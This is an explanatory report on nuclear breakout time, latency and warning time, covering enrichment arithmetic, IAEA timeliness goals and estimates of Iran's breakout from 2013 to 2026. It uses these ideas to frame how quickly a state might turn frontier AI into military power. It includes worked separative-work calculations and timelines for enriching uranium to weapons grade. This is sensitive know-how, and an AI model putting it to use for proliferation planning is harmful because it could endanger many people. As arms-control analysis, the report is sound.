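# Nuclear Breakout Time and Latency as Models for AI Military Warning Time

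## What breakout time, latency and warning time mean

Nuclear breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material, which sustains a nuclear chain reaction, for one bomb. Governments use it to judge how close a country is to a weapon. Latency is having the technical means to build a weapon without having built one. Warning time is the time between recognising that a rival has started rushing to build a bomb and the rival succeeding. These ideas grew out of the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but similar reasoning might apply to artificial intelligence. An analyst might try to estimate how fast a state could turn the most capable AI models into decisive military power, meaning the ability to defeat or coerce a major rival despite the rival's forces, including nuclear ones.

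### Why fissile material sets the pace

A nuclear bomb works by splitting atomic nuclei. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The two main materials used are uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 is a form (isotope) of uranium that makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Plutonium barely exists in nature, but reactors produce it when the uranium-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons.

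Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. It is hard because uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, classes uranium at 20 per cent or more as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium exceeds 90 per cent. A state that prefers plutonium has to extract it chemically from spent reactor fuel, a process called reprocessing. The fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control from behind thick shielding.

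In a 1976 essay reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter explained why getting the fissile material determines the schedule. He argued that designing a bomb and making its other parts is much easier, and that a state can do this work while it accumulates the material, without being prevented by nuclear cooperation agreements. A state that plans well therefore has everything else ready by the time it has enough material. Wohlstetter estimated that an enrichment plant using the techniques of his day would cost billions of dollars and take years to build.

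Estimating breakout time also requires a figure for how much material one bomb takes. The IAEA uses a planning figure called the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which nobody can rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. The figure allows for losses during manufacture, and it differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, which a state would still have to enrich further, the agency uses 75 kg of uranium-235. Some analysts give 27 kg for a uranium bomb, which is roughly the same 25 kg of uranium-235 plus the uranium-238 left in weapons-grade metal.

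### Two meanings of breakout

In arms control between the nuclear superpowers, breakout means a sudden expansion beyond treaty limits by a state that already has a large arsenal. Missile defence was an early concern. Washington and Moscow gave up nationwide defences against long-range missiles under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. American officials in the 1980s feared that the Soviet Union would first build the large radars, the slowest component of such a defence, and then rush to add interceptor missiles. The Pentagon's missile-defence office estimated in 1988 that a Soviet system with thousands of interceptors would take until after 2000 to build, even if the treaty ended at once.

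Stored warheads raised the same worry about offensive forces. Before the talks that produced New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range weapons, the United States proposed to limit only deployed warheads. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) records Russia's objection that either side could keep unlimited missiles and warheads in reserve, leave the treaty and expand its forces quickly. Negotiators responded by also capping launchers, including empty ones.

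New START expired in February 2026. *The Aftermath*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), estimated how fast the United States could now load its stored weapons. Bombers could take on weapons within days or weeks. Submarines would need many months, because each has to return to port in turn, and putting missiles back into 50 empty silos would probably take several years. Breakout time therefore depends on the delivery system. Bombers are the fastest to load, but FAS warns that live weapons on bombers are more exposed to accidents and terrorist attack.

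In nonproliferation, the effort to keep more states from getting the bomb, breakout has the narrower meaning of a dash by a state without nuclear weapons to produce enough material for one bomb. Olli Heinonen, formerly the IAEA's deputy head for safeguards (the agency's system of accounting and inspection), gave the usual definition of breakout time in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* as the time required to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set a target of one year. Breakout time doesn't include turning the material into a weapon that a missile can carry, which would take several months or longer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*.

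### Close to a bomb without breaking the rules

People worried about warning time before anyone estimated a breakout time for Iran. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, relied partly on the hope that reactor operators could make plutonium unfit for weapons by leaving fuel in the reactor longer. Wohlstetter recalled that this, combined with strict controls, would have given two to three years' warning. But such plutonium can still explode, and the international authority the plan called for never came into being.

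Wohlstetter's essay "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" appeared in the Winter 1976/77 issue of *Foreign Policy* (Krepon 2009, *Albert Wohlstetter on Proliferation*). Wohlstetter argued that inspectors checked for diversion, the removal of nuclear material from peaceful use, but the rules of the time let a state separate plutonium and stockpile it as future reactor fuel. A government could therefore hold material only days or hours from a bomb, and inspectors would have nothing to report until it chose to use the plutonium in a weapon.

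Wohlstetter measured how close a country was to a bomb by the form in which it held its plutonium. Plutonium still inside spent fuel was the safest, because extracting it required a plant costing $75 million to $100 million. If reactors ran on fresh fuel that mixed plutonium with uranium, a 1,400-square-foot laboratory costing about $235,000 might separate 5 kg a day, producing one significant quantity (8 kg) in less than two days. Plutonium that a country had already separated could become metal within a week. Between 1968 and 1976 the United States shipped 104 kg of separated plutonium to Japan, enough for 13 bombs at 8 kg each. Wohlstetter compared this with the United States in the spring of 1947, when its plutonium bombs lay in pieces in crates, it had no trained assembly teams, and a skilled team would have needed several days to put one together. Under the export rules of 1976, a country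 that had promised not to build a bomb could legally come closer than that to exploding one.

The nuclear industry replied that plutonium from power reactors makes only weak and unreliable explosives. If that were true, the stockpiles would not count towards a bomb. Using the wartime record, Wohlstetter calculated that even if a device like the first American plutonium bomb went off as early as it possibly could, it would still yield the equivalent of around a thousand tons of TNT and kill people across nearly a square mile. Such a weapon would not suit an advanced army well, but it would serve a government that wanted a last-resort threat against a city.

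Wohlstetter did not think that every state able to build a bomb would do so, and he was scathing about forecasters who assumed this. In 1960 the writer C. P. Snow had predicted that a dozen or more states would have the bomb in perhaps six years, but only three more countries exploded a nuclear device in the 22 years after Britain's first test. Wohlstetter thought political will mattered more than competence. He worried that civilian nuclear programmes were bringing countries closer to a bomb, so that a smaller political impulse would be enough to make them build one.

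### Timely warning in law and in inspection

Congress wrote a warning test into American law with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The test, in the U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements* section, applies when another country wants to reprocess American-supplied fuel at a plant that had not done such work before the Act, or to transfer more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium to a state without nuclear weapons. The Secretaries of Energy and State must first judge that this will not significantly raise the risk of proliferation. Their "foremost consideration" has to be whether the United States would get "timely warning" of a diversion "well in advance" of when the state could turn the material into an explosive. Under this test, the time needed to notice a diversion has to be clearly shorter than the time needed to build an explosive.

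Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, describes a systematic dismantling of the timely-warning standard from 1978 to 1996, when American governments gave some trading partners long-term advance consent to reprocess. One such agreement offered Japan blanket approval, even for plants that did not yet exist, and Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that it failed the standard.

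The IAEA makes the same comparison when it decides how often to inspect. It starts from conversion time, the time needed to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state already has the workshops, has rehearsed with substitute materials, and has completed and tested the non-nuclear components. It excludes transport and final assembly. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly correspond to conversion time. The IAEA uses this rule to set its timeliness goals, the target periods for detecting an abrupt diversion, which it listed in its 2001 glossary.

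| Material | Time to convert into bomb parts | IAEA timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, or in fresh mixed fuel | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

In every row the goal equals or exceeds the longest conversion time. If a state takes plutonium metal the day after an inspection, it can finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the next monthly inspection. Monthly inspections can deter a government that fears discovery, and they will show that material is missing, but they do not meet the American test of warning well in advance. The agency also allows longer periods for states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity, and in the early 2000s it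 began designing inspection approaches for individual states.

### The three ideas on one timeline

Suppose a state runs a declared enrichment plant, could produce one significant quantity in seven months, and tries to hide that it is doing so. Seven months is close to Heinonen's figure for Iran before the 2015 agreement if Iran had started from natural uranium. According to Heinonen, inspectors depend heavily on samples from the plant. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round with the state's explanations would take at least one more.

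| Time | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Years before | The state enriches uranium for civilian use and trains engineers; it has no bomb | Latency |
| Month 0 | It starts enriching to weapons grade | Breakout time begins |
| Month 3 | Other governments recognise the dash | Warning time begins |
| Month 7 | It has enough material for one bomb | Breakout time (seven months) and warning time (four months) end |
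| Afterwards | It makes and mounts the weapon | Weaponization |

Latency is a condition that can last for decades. From 2007 onwards, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had the scientific, technical and industrial capacity to produce nuclear weapons if it chose to. Breakout time is a duration that analysts calculate from a state's equipment and material, regardless of its intentions.

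Warning time also depends on the observers. Heinonen thought that if the same state dashed openly, the IAEA would notice within perhaps two weeks, leaving six and a half of the seven months. If the state used an entirely secret plant, the warning could fall to zero. Better inspection lengthens warning time even if the state's centrifuges stay the same. Heinonen treated breakout time as detection time plus "action time", the time other countries need to bring the state back into line. Arms-control lawyers and diplomats use a similar standard, detection in time to respond.

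### The same question for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Developers train such a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

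An analyst who wanted a figure for a rival's AI comparable to the seven-month nuclear estimate would have to state both a starting point and a dangerous threshold, because no agency has fixed a significant quantity for AI. Nuclear breakout time can be estimated because the threshold is a mass of material and the scarce ingredient is a substance that inspectors can measure. Compute looks like the nearest counterpart, since chips are physical objects and a frontier model needs a great many of them. Model weights fit the comparison badly because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, whereas stealing 25 kg of uranium-235 leaves a gap in the owner's accounts that inspectors look for.

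Nonproliferation analysts mostly estimate how long a country without nuclear weapons would take to build its first bomb. But some of the states best placed to turn frontier AI into military power already have large armed forces and nuclear weapons, and in that respect they are closer to the superpowers with warheads in storage. An estimate for them has to include how long a model takes to reach the forces that would use it. That time may vary as much between parts of a military as the time needed to load stored warheads varies between bombers and missile silos.

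## How nuclear breakout time is calculated

To estimate breakout time, an analyst works out how much more enrichment a state must do to have one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium, divides that by how much enrichment its centrifuges can do in a month, and adds time for practical delays. Analysts have made this estimate most often for Iran. Outsiders could make it themselves because the IAEA regularly reported how much enriched uranium Iran had and how many centrifuges it was running.

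### What the analyst counts

Analysts must choose how much material counts as one bomb, and most start from the IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235. *Uranium*, a chapter of the Belfer Center's guide to the 2015 agreement with Iran, equates this to about 28 kg of uranium metal enriched to 90 per cent, or about 40 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Only about two-thirds of the gas by weight is uranium, so an analyst who mistakes kilograms of gas for kilograms of uranium overstates a stockpile by almost half.

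In 2015 the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, assumed that Iran would build a smaller bomb with a 16 kg core, the amount in a design that Iraq was trying to perfect in the 1980s. It also assumed that Iran would lose a fifth of its uranium in processing and would therefore have to enrich 20 kg. Some experts thought a moderately skilled team could build a bomb with as little as 7 kg. Breakout time falls in proportion to the amount of uranium needed.

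The calculation also depends on how much enriched uranium the state has, how far it has enriched that uranium, and the uranium's chemical form. Chemical form matters because centrifuges can enrich uranium only as a gas. By late 2015 Iran had converted its uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent into solid oxide, much of it for reactor fuel. It could have turned unused oxide back into gas, but the Wisconsin Project could not tell how long that would take.

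Analysts rate centrifuges by how many separative work units (SWU) each performs in a year. The IR-1, Iran's first-generation machine, averaged about 0.79 SWU a year at Iran's main plant, Natanz, while the Washington Institute gave a range of 0.75 to 1. Newer machines are harder to rate. The IR-2m had a nominal rating of 5 SWU but achieved about 3.7 when many of them ran together, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016). Modern commercial centrifuges in the United States and Europe perform about 50 SWU a year. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) cites a New York Times report that the American government ran its own set of IR-1s to check its assumptions.

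### The separative-work formula

Enrichment splits a batch of uranium, the feed, into a smaller enriched product and a larger depleted remainder, the tails. Let F, P and T be the masses of feed, product and tails, and f, p and t the share of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears, and no uranium-235 disappears, so

F = P + T and F·f = P·p + T·t

Together these give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

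F/P = (p − t) / (f − t)

These equations give the amount of uranium a state needs but not the effort of separating it. The measure of effort goes back to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 developed the idea that a batch of uranium has a value depending on its concentration, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*. Separative work is the value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in:

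SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. V(x) is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction, so depleted tails have value too. With masses in kilograms, the result is in separative work units (SWU), which analysts use to rate centrifuges. SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* points out that the SWU isn't a unit of energy. The same job takes the same number of SWU in an old plant as in a modern one.

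Take natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, a product at 90 per cent and tails at 0.3 per cent. Each kilogram of product needs 0.897 / 0.00411 = 218.25 kg of feed and leaves 217.25 kg of tails. The values are 1.76 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work per kilogram is

1.76 + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

One significant quantity is 27.8 kg of this product, which takes about 5,400 SWU. If the plant leaves 0.4 per cent uranium-235 in the tails, the work falls to 170 SWU per kilogram of product, or about 4,700 SWU in total. However, each kilogram then requires 288 kg of natural uranium instead of 218. A state in a hurry, with plenty of natural uranium but too few centrifuges, would accept the extra waste. Heinonen's figure of 5,000 SWU in the Washington Institute's fact sheet lies between the two totals.

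### Why the first steps take most of the work

Most of the enrichment effort goes into the early stages, when the uranium is still far below weapons grade. The formula gives the following figures for one significant quantity, assuming 0.3 per cent tails throughout.

| Enrichment level | Uranium needed at this level | Share of the work already done | SWU still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 0% | 5,360 |
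| 3.67% (reactor fuel) | 740 kg | 64% | 1,920 |
| 20% | 126 kg | 90% | 510 |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 130 |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 28 kg | 100% | 0 |

Natural uranium contains about one atom of uranium-235 for every 140 of uranium-238. The ratio is about one to 26 at 3.67 per cent enrichment, one to four at 20 per cent, three to two at 60 per cent and nine to one at 90 per cent. Each step multiplies the ratio by between five and seven. A centrifuge raises the ratio by about the same small factor whatever the mixture, so each step takes roughly the same number of passes through the machines. But the amount of uranium making those passes falls from about six tonnes in the first step to 42 kg in the last.

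According to the Arms Control Association, enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. In the 2026 explainer *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist Holdren calculated that uranium at 60 per cent is 97 per cent of the way to the 93 per cent that weapon designers prefer.

A state that already has 60 per cent material can shorten the last step further by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. If the tails are 20 per cent enriched, each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes only 2.2 SWU, and a significant quantity takes about 60. This uses 49 kg of the 60 per cent material instead of 42, but the state can feed the tails back in later. Holdren's figure for the same step is higher, 5.3 SWU per kilogram, because he assumed a slightly purer product and a plant that recovers nearly all the uranium-235. Breakout is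 short under either assumption because so little enrichment work remains.

### From work to months

Iran had about 9,000 working IR-1 centrifuges in early 2015. At 1 SWU each per year, they would have needed between six and seven months to do 5,000 SWU. If Iran had also switched on its other 9,000 machines, the time would have fallen to about three months. Using its existing stock of 3.5 per cent uranium as feed for all the machines would have reduced the time further, to four to six weeks.

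The practical delays are harder to estimate. A chain of centrifuges, called a cascade, is inefficient at making weapons-grade uranium if it was laid out to make reactor fuel, and rearranging the pipework takes time. New cascades have to run for a while before they yield product. Some machines will break when operators stop and restart them, and some uranium is lost in the process. But a state could speed up the dash by installing extra machines. The Arms Control Association says estimates for the same country vary partly because analysts judge these points differently.

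In 2015 Heinonen calculated that 6,500 IR-1 centrifuges, the number press reports then gave for the deal, would need about nine months to break out starting from natural uranium. The American government was promising a year, and he wrote that it was important to know what parameters it had used. Other outside experts thought the government's estimate was too long because it ignored centrifuges in storage. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that a 12-month breakout time would drop to seven months if Iran reinstalled its stored IR-2ms.

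Iran had never made weapons-grade uranium, and the Belfer guide argues that it too could not have been confident of its breakout time, because it might have run into technical problems.

### What the 2015 agreement limited

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, limited every term of this calculation. Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges. For ten years, the agreement allowed it to keep 6,104 IR-1s installed and to enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them. The surplus machines went into storage under IAEA monitoring. For 15 years, Iran could not enrich above 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kg of gas enriched to that level.

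At 0.9 SWU each, 5,060 IR-1s perform about 4,550 SWU a year, so they would need about 13 months to perform 5,000 SWU starting from natural uranium. Iran could save about two and a half months by using its 300 kg of enriched gas, which contains about 200 kg of uranium and has already received about 950 SWU of enrichment. The American estimate of a year also accounted for cascades that were not laid out to make weapons-grade uranium, which lengthens the time.

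The limit on the uranium stock mattered more than the limit on machines. The Wisconsin Project calculated, using its smaller bomb size, that Iran's 9,000 machines could have produced enough material for a bomb in 1.6 months from the low-enriched uranium the country had in 2015. Cutting the machines to 5,060 without reducing the stock would have extended this only to 2.9 months. Removing the stock but keeping 9,000 machines would have extended it to 6.8 months, and doing both extended it to 12 months.

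The stock limit worked because the agreement also capped the enrichment level. If Iran had been allowed 300 kg of gas at 20 per cent, it would have had more than enough material for one bomb. The remaining enrichment would have taken about 510 SWU, which 5,060 IR-1s could do in roughly six weeks.

### Why negotiators chose one year

The idea of a one-year breakout time first became prominent in January 2014, according to the Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One Year Breakout Really Mean*. Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as President Obama's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction, told an interviewer that a year's notice would give the United States "more than enough time to destroy the facility", and that he thought the White House would settle for a year. By October 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry was describing a minimum of a year as the goal of the talks, though he spoke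 only of an opportunity to respond, not of force. By early 2015 the British foreign secretary was calling it the negotiators' "key red line".

A one-year breakout time was meant to leave time to detect a violation, impose new sanctions, and attack if the sanctions failed. Robert Goldston, a physicist at Princeton, objected that no sanctions would change the mind of a government desperate enough to break out at a plant under inspection. If he was right, the year would in practice only provide time for military action.

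Nobody in the government explained publicly why breakout time should be 12 months and not nine or 15. PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015) quotes a March 2015 briefing at which a reporter asked this question. The American official replied that it was so long ago that they would have to go back and check, then pointed to calculations that relied on classified information. A government can use such calculations to work out how long a given set of limits would hold Iran back, but how long is long enough is a political judgement that depends on how fast other governments can agree on a response.

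The one-year breakout requirement, however loosely chosen, let negotiators compare different kinds of concessions. Another official told reporters the same week that every combination of limits had to meet the requirement, so the Americans had to make up in one area for anything they gave away in another (Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks (Excerpts)* (2015)). Such comparisons are possible because stocks of enriched uranium can be converted into the equivalent enrichment work. The permitted 300 kg of gas was worth about as much as a year's output from a thousand IR-1s. The official also described modelling by the American nuclear laboratories, and reported that the six powers, each with its own model, had got "remarkably similar results". They would all have used the same physics, so any disagreement could only have come from the practical assumptions.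 Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* similarly argues that the measure is quantitative and makes scenarios easy to compare, though it warns against over-simplification.

### How the margin was to shrink after year 10

The White House promised that the year-long margin would last at least ten years, and officials spoke of a "soft landing" afterwards, as Iran earned back trust (White House's *Background Press Call on the Iran Framework Negotiations*). In an interview with NPR (2015), President Obama said the more relevant fear was that in years 13 to 15 Iran would have advanced centrifuges and breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero".

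Under a confidential enrichment plan that the Associated Press obtained in 2016, Iran would replace its 5,060 IR-1s in years 11 to 13 with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 machines, which together would perform about 12,500 SWU a year. It would also add one cascade each of the newer IR-6 and IR-8. The Institute for Science and International Security put the total at about 14,600 SWU a year, roughly three times the starting capacity, and divided the original 12 months by three to get a breakout time of four months at the end of year 13. Before seeing the plan, it had estimated six months. The Arms Control Association had expected the limits in those years to keep Iran's capacity the same.

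Dividing by three is only approximate, because faster centrifuges don't shorten the time needed to rearrange cascades. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* used the same kind of scaling with different assumptions about the centrifuges and estimated a breakout time of about ten weeks from year 13. It also showed how much the stock limit, which lasted until year 15, still constrained breakout. To break out within four weeks, Iran would need the equivalent of 65,000 IR-1s with only 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, but about 30,000 with 1,800 kg. The centre therefore put the real danger in year 16, when breakout could take less than three weeks.

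### The estimates for Iran from 2013 to 2025

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did not run on schedule. The United States left it in May 2018, and from July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding the agreement's limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives the official American estimates of Iran's breakout time from 2022 onwards.

| Date | Estimated breakout time | Iran's position | Reported by |
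|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, before the interim deal | 2–3 months | More than 10,000 IR-1s running; about 200 kg of gas at 20% | Arms Control Association |
| 2016 to early 2019 | 12 months | 5,060 IR-1s enriching; at most 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | Arms Control Association |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Over 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred newer machines; 1,088 kg at 2–4.5% | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | Enriching to 60% since 2021 | Congressional Research Service |
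| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | More than 400 kg at 60% | Congressional Research Service |

Between 2019 and mid-2020, Iran increased its number of working IR-1 centrifuges by about a fifth, but its estimated breakout time fell by at least half. Most of the drop came from growth in its stock of low-enriched uranium, which had become more than enough for one bomb if enriched further.

By 2025, Iran's breakout time depended little on how many centrifuges it had. Holdren puts the country's capacity before the American and Israeli strikes that June at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. At the lower figure, the 60 SWU needed to enrich one bomb's worth of uranium from 60 per cent to weapons grade would take about nine hours, and a twentieth of that capacity could do it in about a week. An estimate of "less than one week" therefore mostly reflects how fast technicians can connect and start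 the right cascades.

The strikes made the inputs uncertain. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* estimated one to three months if Iran still had access to its whole stock and to thousands of centrifuges stored elsewhere, because it could install nine cascades in about six weeks and enrich enough uranium for one weapon in another five to ten days. If the 20 and 60 per cent material was destroyed or buried, Iran would have to start again from low-enriched uranium and rebuild its capacity, which would take at least six to 12 months. Holdren calculated that with a quarter of the 60 per cent stock and 1 per cent of its old centrifuges, Iran could produce enough uranium for three weapons in four and a half months.

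He also pointed out that uranium enriched to 60 per cent can produce a nuclear explosion without further enrichment. A quarter of the stock would make one bomb of 10 to 15 kilotons, though the bomb would be too heavy for a missile. If a government is willing to use such a weapon, a breakout time calculated to 90 per cent includes enrichment the government does not need.

### The 2026 proposal for zero stock and zero enrichment

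In 2026 American and Iranian negotiators discussed a stricter deal than the JCPOA, under which Iran would keep no enriched uranium and stop enriching for some years. Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short* estimates the effect of such a deal with a deliberately crude model, which assumes that one bomb needs 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. In the model, Iran first makes about 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, which takes 4.7 SWU per kilogram, then uses another 1,000 SWU to enrich it to 90 per cent.

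The model first uses the JCPOA as a check. Iran begins with 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and an enrichment capacity of 5,000 SWU a year, and installs two more cascades of 170 IR-1s each month. It reaches 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium at the end of the seventh month and needs just under two more months for the final enrichment. With time added to rearrange the cascades, the total is close to the official one-year estimate.

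The model then keeps the JCPOA's starting limits but uses Iran's 2025 capabilities. By then, Iran had shown it could install about six cascades a month, using centrifuges that each perform about 6 SWU a year. Each month adds about 6,100 SWU of annual capacity, more than the JCPOA allowed in total. Iran gets its 1,000 kg in just over three months, and total breakout time falls to four or five months.

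Removing every centrifuge and every kilogram of enriched uranium adds only about two months to that, giving six or seven. In the first month Iran has nothing running, but by the fifth it can make more than 400 kg of low-enriched uranium a month. Since nothing would be left to remove, a deal could not gain more time through further cuts. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials already believed that Iran's breakout time would have stayed below a year even if it had gone back to the JCPOA's limits, because of what it had learned from running better centrifuges.

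The weakest assumption is that Iran has enough centrifuges to install at that speed. In 2025 it may have been installing machines it had made earlier, and the strikes damaged its factories. Since IAEA monitoring of centrifuge manufacturing largely ended in 2021, outsiders can't tell how many machines remain. If Iran installed three cascades a month instead of six, the same calculation would lengthen the low-enriched stage only from five months to seven, because capacity would still grow each month. *Coming Up Short* suggests adding terms on centrifuges, such as destroying stored machines and restoring inspection of the factories that make them.

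## What the nuclear estimate leaves out

A breakout estimate for Iran measures the time the country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium gas for one bomb. It leaves out the work of turning the gas into a usable bomb, any plant that inspectors don't know about, and the government's intentions. Officials quoted short breakout times just before the attacks on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. The most important input to the calculation is Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which the IAEA has been unable to verify since the June 2025 attacks.

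### From enriched gas to a usable bomb

Weapons-grade uranium leaves the centrifuges as a gas, which cannot explode. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran would still have to convert the gas into powder, make a metal core from the powder, assemble the core with separately developed parts, and fit the weapon to a missile. Iran had already explored much of this. In a 2011 annex on the possible military side of the programme, the IAEA described attempts to turn highly enriched uranium compounds into metal and shape weapon-sized parts, work on a detonator, and studies of how to pair a warhead with the Shahab missile.

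Estimates of how long these steps would take vary widely. According to press leaks, an assessment given to Israel's defence minister, Benny Gantz, in June 2020 put Iran six months from enough material for a bomb but about two years from the bomb itself. If both periods began with the decision to build, enrichment was only a quarter of the total. Former American officials thought weaponization could take about a year. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute reported that some people expected assembling a bomb to take Iran two years, while others assumed most of the work was already done. Estimates of enrichment time in mid-2020 ranged only from three to six months. They varied less because analysts could start from the IAEA's counts of machines and material, but had no such count for progress on weapon design.

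Testing makes it harder to say when a country has finished developing a weapon. Countries developing nuclear weapons have typically carried out several large tests, particularly to make warheads light enough for missiles. Iran has never tested a nuclear weapon, and the sensors that monitor the nuclear test ban would very likely detect an attempt. Without a test, Iran would rely on a single untried device.

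In a 2015 critique, FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, rejected one bomb's worth of uranium as a meaningful threshold. It called the usual figure "nominal" breakout time and proposed an "effective" breakout time, the time a state needs to enrich enough uranium to be reasonably certain of ending up with a working weapon. A government with material for one bomb could test it and have nothing left, or keep it without proof that it worked. FPRI argued that even material for three bombs might not be enough, since North Korea once had two failed tests in a row.

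This objection was strong in 2015, because under the nuclear deal's limits Iran would have needed about three years to enrich enough uranium for three bombs if it added no centrifuges. It was much weaker by 2025. Each bomb made from uranium already enriched to 60 per cent needed only about 60 SWU of further enrichment, so Iran's full set of centrifuges could in theory have done the work for three bombs in little more than a day.

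There is still a good case for measuring how long a state needs to produce the fissile material. The Arms Control Association accepts that this is arguably the most difficult step, and that the later work is easier to hide and harder to measure. Wohlstetter argued that a state could also have the rest of the weapon ready in advance. By the IAEA's figures, it would then need only one to three weeks to make the uranium parts. Governments that waited for signs of assembly might see none. Describing breakout time as the time to a bomb is misleading because it makes the danger look closer than it is.

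### Plants that inspectors do not know about

Breakout estimates count the centrifuges at known plants. Iran's underground plant at Fordow became public knowledge only in 2009. FPRI argued that if Iran expected air strikes, it would try to break out there rather than at its larger, more exposed plant at Natanz.

Estimates for Fordow differed even after outsiders knew about it. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thought 3,000 IR-1s there could enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb in about a year. Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka of the Federation of American Scientists estimated four years. At 0.9 SWU per machine per year, the usual formula gives just under two years. FPRI thought the exact time mattered less once the machines were running deep underground, where bombs might not reach them. Iran would be most vulnerable while it moved equipment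 in, but other governments might not see that as a reason for war.

Newer centrifuges make a secret plant smaller and easier to hide. If Iran ran one cascade of 170 machines at an undeclared site, each performing 6 SWU a year (about what its better centrifuges achieved by 2025), the cascade would perform about 1,020 SWU a year. The time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb would depend on the uranium Iran fed into it.

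| Uranium fed into the hidden cascade | Work needed for one bomb | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 5,360 SWU | More than five years |
| 3.67% | 1,920 SWU | Almost two years |
| 20% | 510 SWU | Six months |
| 60% | 130 SWU | Six to seven weeks |

The last figure falls to about three weeks if the operators leave more uranium-235 in the tails. All these times exclude start-up and breakdowns. A small secret plant is therefore a slow route to a bomb unless the state can supply it with highly enriched uranium made elsewhere.

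Inspection was supposed to cover this gap. The Arms Control Association argued that the intrusive monitoring under the 2015 agreement made other governments more likely to detect a breakout attempt. The IAEA's monthly checks on highly enriched uranium would probably expose a transfer to a hidden cascade, although a cascade that needed only three weeks could finish before the next visit.

FPRI doubted that outsiders knew how many centrifuges Iran had. It cited Heinonen's 2014 view that Iran might have thousands of IR-2m machines, or parts for them, outside its declared plants. It also put little trust in plans to disable surplus machines. North Korea had reversed similar measures faster than expected, and the Institute for Science and International Security could not identify any disabling method that would take Iran more than six months to undo.

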